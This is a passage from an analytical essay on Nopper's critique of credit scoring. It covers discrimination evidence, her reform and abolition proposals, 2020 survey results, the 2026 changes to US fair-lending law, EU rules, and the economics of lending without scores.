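Lenders without scores might rely more on loan officers, who may discriminate more. Bakker and colleagues describe research by Butler, Mayer and Weston, who found that Black and Hispanic applicants for car loans had approval rates 1.5 percentage points lower than white applicants with similar creditworthiness. The same borrowers faced no racial gap in credit card lending, where algorithms make the decisions. Bartlett and colleagues found that online lenders, which automate their decisions, still discriminated, but 40 percent less than traditional lenders.

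Nopper does not treat human judgment as a safe alternative to scoring. She told Weeks that discrimination can come from an individual loan officer, a bank's own index or a map of supposedly risky neighborhoods, and that all criminal sentencing is risk assessment, with or without software. Her larger aim is an economy where people do not have to borrow so much for housing, medical care and education. But people will keep applying for car loans in the meantime, and neither the House statement nor the interview explains how lenders should choose among them without scores. On the evidence above, letting loan officers decide again would probably make discrimination worse.

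### Anti-Blackness and racial capitalism

Nopper's argument has some similarities to racial capitalism, the view that capitalism has developed through racial hierarchy and continues to depend on it. She does not use the term in either the House statement or the interview. She writes about a for-profit scoring industry and about anti-Blackness, meaning racism specifically against Black people. With Weeks, she also talks about financialization, the growing role of financial companies in everyday life. Her example is direct deposit, which means many workers now need a bank account to get paid.

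Nopper comes closest to racial capitalism when she extends an idea from the scholar Jared Sexton, who calls Black people the "prototypical targets" of the criminal punishment system. She says the same of the economy, arguing that the treatment of Black people becomes a template for how the economy treats everyone else. A theorist of racial capitalism could agree, but would also have to show that capitalism needs racial hierarchy to keep going. Nopper's case against fairness fixes does not depend on that claim. The visibility penalty does require a discriminatory system, by her definition, but her objection to making people's opportunities depend on a score would still apply if every racial group had the same average score.

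## Regulating credit scores or abolishing them

Nopper objects to a society organized around scores, but several of her proposals would keep credit scoring, at least for a while. They range from removing one kind of debt from credit reports to reorganizing the economy so that people need to borrow less.

### Nopper's proposals

Nopper's most modest proposal, in her 2020 report, urged lawmakers to exclude medical debt from credit reports immediately, because care is expensive and many Americans depend on a job for health insurance. She also wanted a moratorium on all negative credit reporting during the COVID-19 pandemic and beyond. Members of Congress had introduced a four-month version in March 2020, but the bill stalled. The credit industry offered to mark missed payments with a natural-disaster code instead. Ed Mierzwinski of the consumer group PIRG replied that the negative information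 would still be in the system.

Removing medical debt from credit scores changes the data but keeps the scores, so it resembles the fairness fixes that Nopper's argument gives reason to reject. But it gives lenders less information about people, whereas adding rent and phone records gives them more. Nopper can therefore support removing medical debt without adding to the visibility penalty.

She also wants companies to publish how they calculate scores. This has the same limit as Citron and Pasquale's safeguards, since the woman who lost her job could see how much each late bill had lowered her score but still wouldn't get the apartment. Nopper told Weeks that transparency sometimes amounts to "saying the quiet part out loud", because a company can reveal how it scores people without losing any of its power over them.

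Her third proposal is a public credit registry, which the government would run to replace or compete with the private credit bureaus. Dēmos and Senator Bernie Sanders had both called for one. Sanders wanted the registry's algorithm to be public and free of racial bias. Nopper calls this a worthy goal but quotes the writer Elena Botella's warning that scores will be biased as long as the economy is. In the House statement, Nopper describes the Dēmos plan as a "powerful change" from the for-profit system. She adds that researchers would first need to find out which alternative data, if any, a registry could use without exposing people to new penalties.

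A registry would address her complaint about profit, since no company would gain by collecting more data or selling more scores, but not her complaint about scoring itself. She told Weeks that a registry is probably one of the better short-term options, but that it "capitulates" to a life run through financial institutions. She sees its main use as political, because it could show how closely companies examine people's lives to produce a score and start an argument about whether anyone needs one. She does not want campaigners to stop once they have won a registry.

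The fourth proposal is to eliminate credit scoring. In 2020 Nopper wrote that "we can consider if credit scoring needs to exist at all". Neither the 2020 report nor the House statement contains a draft law or a timetable.

Nopper's most far-reaching proposal is that the federal government regulate the cost of living more strongly and treat housing, health care and education as public goods. The proposal has little to do with scores themselves, but many people borrow to pay for these things or fall behind on the bills. If hospitals didn't bill patients, for example, there would be no hospital debt for credit bureaus to record.

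### What likely voters thought in 2020

The Data for Progress survey covered some of these other ideas as well as social media data. It polled a web panel of likely voters on July 24 and 25, 2020. The table below combines the answers Nopper published into total support and total opposition. The remaining respondents answered "don't know".

| Proposal | All (support–oppose) | Black respondents | White respondents |
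|---|---|---|---|
| Add rent, utility and phone payments | 56%–28% | 43%–38% | 58%–27% |
| Add social media activity | 26%–62% | 36%–50% | 24%–65% |
| Exclude medical debt | 61%–27% | 57%–28% | 63%–25% |
| Publish how scores are calculated | 68%–19% | 50%–30% | 71%–16% |
| Create a public credit registry | 57%–24% | 49%–27% | 60%–22% |

Black respondents were much less supportive than white respondents of adding rent and utility payments to credit scores, although advocates often promote the change as a way to help Black borrowers. They were also less supportive of publishing the calculations. Nopper wonders whether they feared some harm from making scores and the scoring process public, but respondents were not asked for their reasons. Only 184 respondents were Black, so the margin of error for their figures is about seven percentage points, compared with 2.7 for the whole sample.

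Nopper warns policymakers against using the survey results to justify alternative data. Both questions about alternative data included its claimed benefit for people with limited credit histories, but neither included any risk. The registry question similarly described a registry as more transparent and free of for-profit companies, but left out that the government would hold everyone's payment records. No question covered ending credit scoring, so the survey cannot show whether voters would support it.

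The report also gives two sample sizes, 1,318 in the text and 1,367 in the tables, without explaining the difference. The margin of error is 2.7 points for either sample size.

### US law in December 2026

Federal law on lending discrimination has moved away from correcting scores. A car lender might refuse everyone with a score below 700, which could exclude far more Black applicants than white ones. For almost fifty years, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, allowed a disparate impact claim in such a case, without proof that the lender meant to discriminate. The lender had to show that the cut-off met a legitimate business need, and could still lose if a less harmful rule would have met it about as well.

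The CFPB ended this on July 21, 2026, when a new version of the regulation took effect. The regulation now states that the Act does not provide for an "effects test", according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. A lender still may not deliberately use a neutral-looking factor as a stand-in for race. The CFPB argues that the Act's wording covers only intentional discrimination. NCLC, which opposes the change, answers that the Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, and that the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under an employment law with the same wording. In the spring, before the rule took effect, the bureau told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact when supervising lenders, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

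Mortgage applicants can still bring such claims under the Fair Housing Act, and some state laws cover other loans. NCLC notes that every state except Mississippi has some law against credit discrimination, though the laws differ in what they cover. A Mississippi resident bringing such a claim over a refused car loan would therefore have to persuade a court that the CFPB had misread the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

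Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations filed the first in May 2026, but did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. Written arguments in that case continue until January 12, 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). It expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the CFPB may well win there. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group filed the second on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), written for NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs with the Legal Defense Fund.

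The same rule restricts special purpose credit programs, which let lenders help people who would fail their usual tests. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. These programs made a low score less of an obstacle without changing the score. Lenders must still send a notice when they refuse someone, which opens their decisions to some scrutiny.

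The change bears out a concern Nopper raised in 2020, when she quoted the legal scholar Cassandra Jones Havard, who had written that discrimination law still favored claims about "intentional conduct". A lender could defend an unequal result by calling the score a scientific measure of risk. Nopper thinks fairness fixes are insufficient, but her argument does not support abandoning them, and she has consistently called for stronger regulation.

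Medical debt rules are meant to correct credit scores by removing data. In January 2025 the CFPB issued a rule to take medical bills off the credit reports that lenders use, but a federal judge in Texas struck it down that July. The three nationwide credit bureaus had already agreed to leave out paid medical collections, unpaid ones less than a year old and those under $500. Larger unpaid bills can still appear after a year. Several states have passed their own bans, but in October 2025 the CFPB took the position that federal law generally overrides them.

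In mortgages, the main recent change is the wider acceptance of VantageScore 4.0, which may give some renters more accurate scores but does not limit how scores are used. The clearest limits in the United States are in hiring, where several states restrict employers' use of credit reports.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI systems as high-risk if they assess people's creditworthiness, unless they are used to detect fraud. Companies that build high-risk systems must check the quality of their data, document how the systems work and allow for human oversight. People can ask a lender to explain the part AI played in a decision that seriously affects them. These duties would correct credit scores and open them to scrutiny, but lenders could still use the scores. The duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European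 Commission proposed delaying them to December 2, 2027 at the latest.

Since February 2025, the Act has also banned social scoring that leads to unfair treatment, for example when an organization penalizes people for behavior in an unrelated part of their lives. The ban doesn't cover ordinary credit scoring based on relevant financial records. A separate EU directive on consumer credit, due to apply from November 20, 2026, bars lenders from using data from social networks to assess borrowers. That would rule out the Facebook and LinkedIn checks in Nopper's account of digital character.

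### The abolitionist case

Some scholars want to end credit scoring as part of a wider movement against prisons and policing. Friedline, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Credit Scoring as a Carceral Practice*, argue that scoring extends the punishment of Black people that began under slavery. They call scoring "carceral", meaning connected with imprisonment, because a score can control whether people get what they need to survive. *Bad Credit*, an Inquest essay presenting this research, compares debt to probation and electronic ankle monitors. It concludes that credit scoring cannot be reformed, since earlier attempts to reduce racism in scoring led to more surveillance.

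The comparison works best where a score decides who gets housing or a job. It is weaker as an account of how people end up in prison, because the essay does not measure how often a low score leads to arrest or jail. The claim that credit scoring has "consistently failed" to predict repayment also goes too far. In the 51 studies that Friedline and colleagues reviewed, the link between scores and outcomes such as default often weakened once researchers accounted for race, but a score can reflect racial inequality and still predict who will miss payments.

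Hoffman (2021), in *Debt and Policing*, connects credit data to the police more directly. The early credit bureaus collected so much information that the FBI built on it, and Hoffman argues that the relationship continued after Congress began regulating the bureaus in the 1970s. Banks must also report suspicious transactions above $5,000 to the US Treasury, which processed 12 million such reports between 2011 and 2017. Hoffman rejects greater transparency and limits on data, arguing that companies find substitutes for any data they lose and that small reforms make the system look legitimate.

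But much of this evidence concerns files and bank records, so abolishing the three-digit score would leave most of the surveillance in place. A public credit registry might even make surveillance easier, since a government agency would already hold the files. Lawmakers who created one would need to strictly limit police access.

Both works cite Nopper's research on credit data, but neither relies on her when calling for abolition. Hoffman's article, which appeared before Nopper's House statement, uses her 2019 chapter and 2020 report for the history of FICO scores, the number of people without scores and the spread of alternative data. Inquest credits her with the phrase "the datafication of social life" and cites her work on social media.

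Nopper has her own ties to the abolitionist movement. She edited *We Do This 'Til We Free Us* (Haymarket Books, 2021), a collection of writings and interviews by the organizer Mariame Kaba on abolishing prisons and police. According to her Haymarket author page, she also researched and wrote data stories for Colin Kaepernick's *Abolition for the People* series. This background may help explain why she questions whether an institution should exist when others ask how to improve it. But editing Kaba's book does not commit her to the view that credit scoring is a form of imprisonment, and her argument for ending credit scoring does not depend on that view.

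### Lending without scores

If lawmakers banned credit scores, lenders would still have to decide whom to lend to and what to charge. A ban that covered only scores bought from companies such as FICO would leave large banks free to build their own from customers' accounts. Small lenders with less data would be at a disadvantage, and borrowers might face dozens of secret scores instead of a few well-known ones. A ban on all statistical prediction would push lenders toward loan officers' judgment, which has a record of discrimination, or toward simple tests of income and savings. Those tests would hurt people who earn little but always pay their bills.

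Lenders could also charge everyone the same interest rate. In the earlier example, 1,200 of the 2,000 applicants had a 5 percent chance of default and 800 had a 30 percent chance. If each borrows $1,000 for a year, and the lender loses the whole loan when someone defaults and has no other costs, the lender breaks even at an interest rate of *p* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of default.

| Borrowers | Chance of default | Break-even interest on $1,000 |
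|---|---|---|
| Low-risk, priced separately | 5% | $53 |
| High-risk, priced separately | 30% | $429 |
| Everyone at one price | 15% | $176 |

With a single price of $176, high-risk borrowers would each save $253 and low-risk borrowers would each pay $123 more. The disadvantaged group B would gain overall because 600 of its 1,000 members are high-risk, but its 400 low-risk members would lose. The price might also have to rise. If half of the low-risk borrowers decided not to borrow at $176, the lender would have to charge the remaining borrowers about $239.

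A public lender could avoid this by charging everyone $53 and letting taxpayers cover the loss, about $211,000 on $2 million of loans. This subsidy may be a reasonable price for access to credit, but voters would have to agree to pay it every year. It would also leave more people in debt, which Nopper does not want.

Hiller and Jones (2022), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, argue for keeping credit scores but controlling them much more tightly. They compare credit to electricity because most people cannot buy a home or car without credit, so a right to opt out of data collection would mean little. They would regulate scoring companies like utilities and make them prove to a regulator that they test for discriminatory effects, explain their inferences and offer people a way to improve their scores. At present, borrowers have to find and challenge most problems themselves. Nopper also starts from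 people's dependence on credit, but she wants to reduce that dependence.

Abolitionists have proposed some replacements for credit scores. Hoffman suggests credit unions, community land trusts, public banks and lending circles, in which members pool their savings and take turns borrowing. People who know each other can sometimes judge a borrower better than a formula can. A lending circle could cover a car repair, but few could finance a house. Local trust can also exclude people. The *Inquest* essay describes early American credit, which depended on personal relationships, as open only to people of the right race and class. Hoffman warns that community institutions can reproduce racism unless they work against it. The *Inquest* essay admits that its authors "do not yet know" what would follow abolition.

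The best reply to these difficulties is that lending is only one use of credit scores. Landlords and employers do not need to price a loan, so lawmakers could stop them from using credit records without first solving the problem of car loans. People would also need fewer loans if they had public health care, free college and affordable housing. The order of these changes matters because, if a ban on scores came first, the woman who lost her job would still have to find an apartment, and a landlord who could not check her credit might ask for recent pay stubs, which she does not have.
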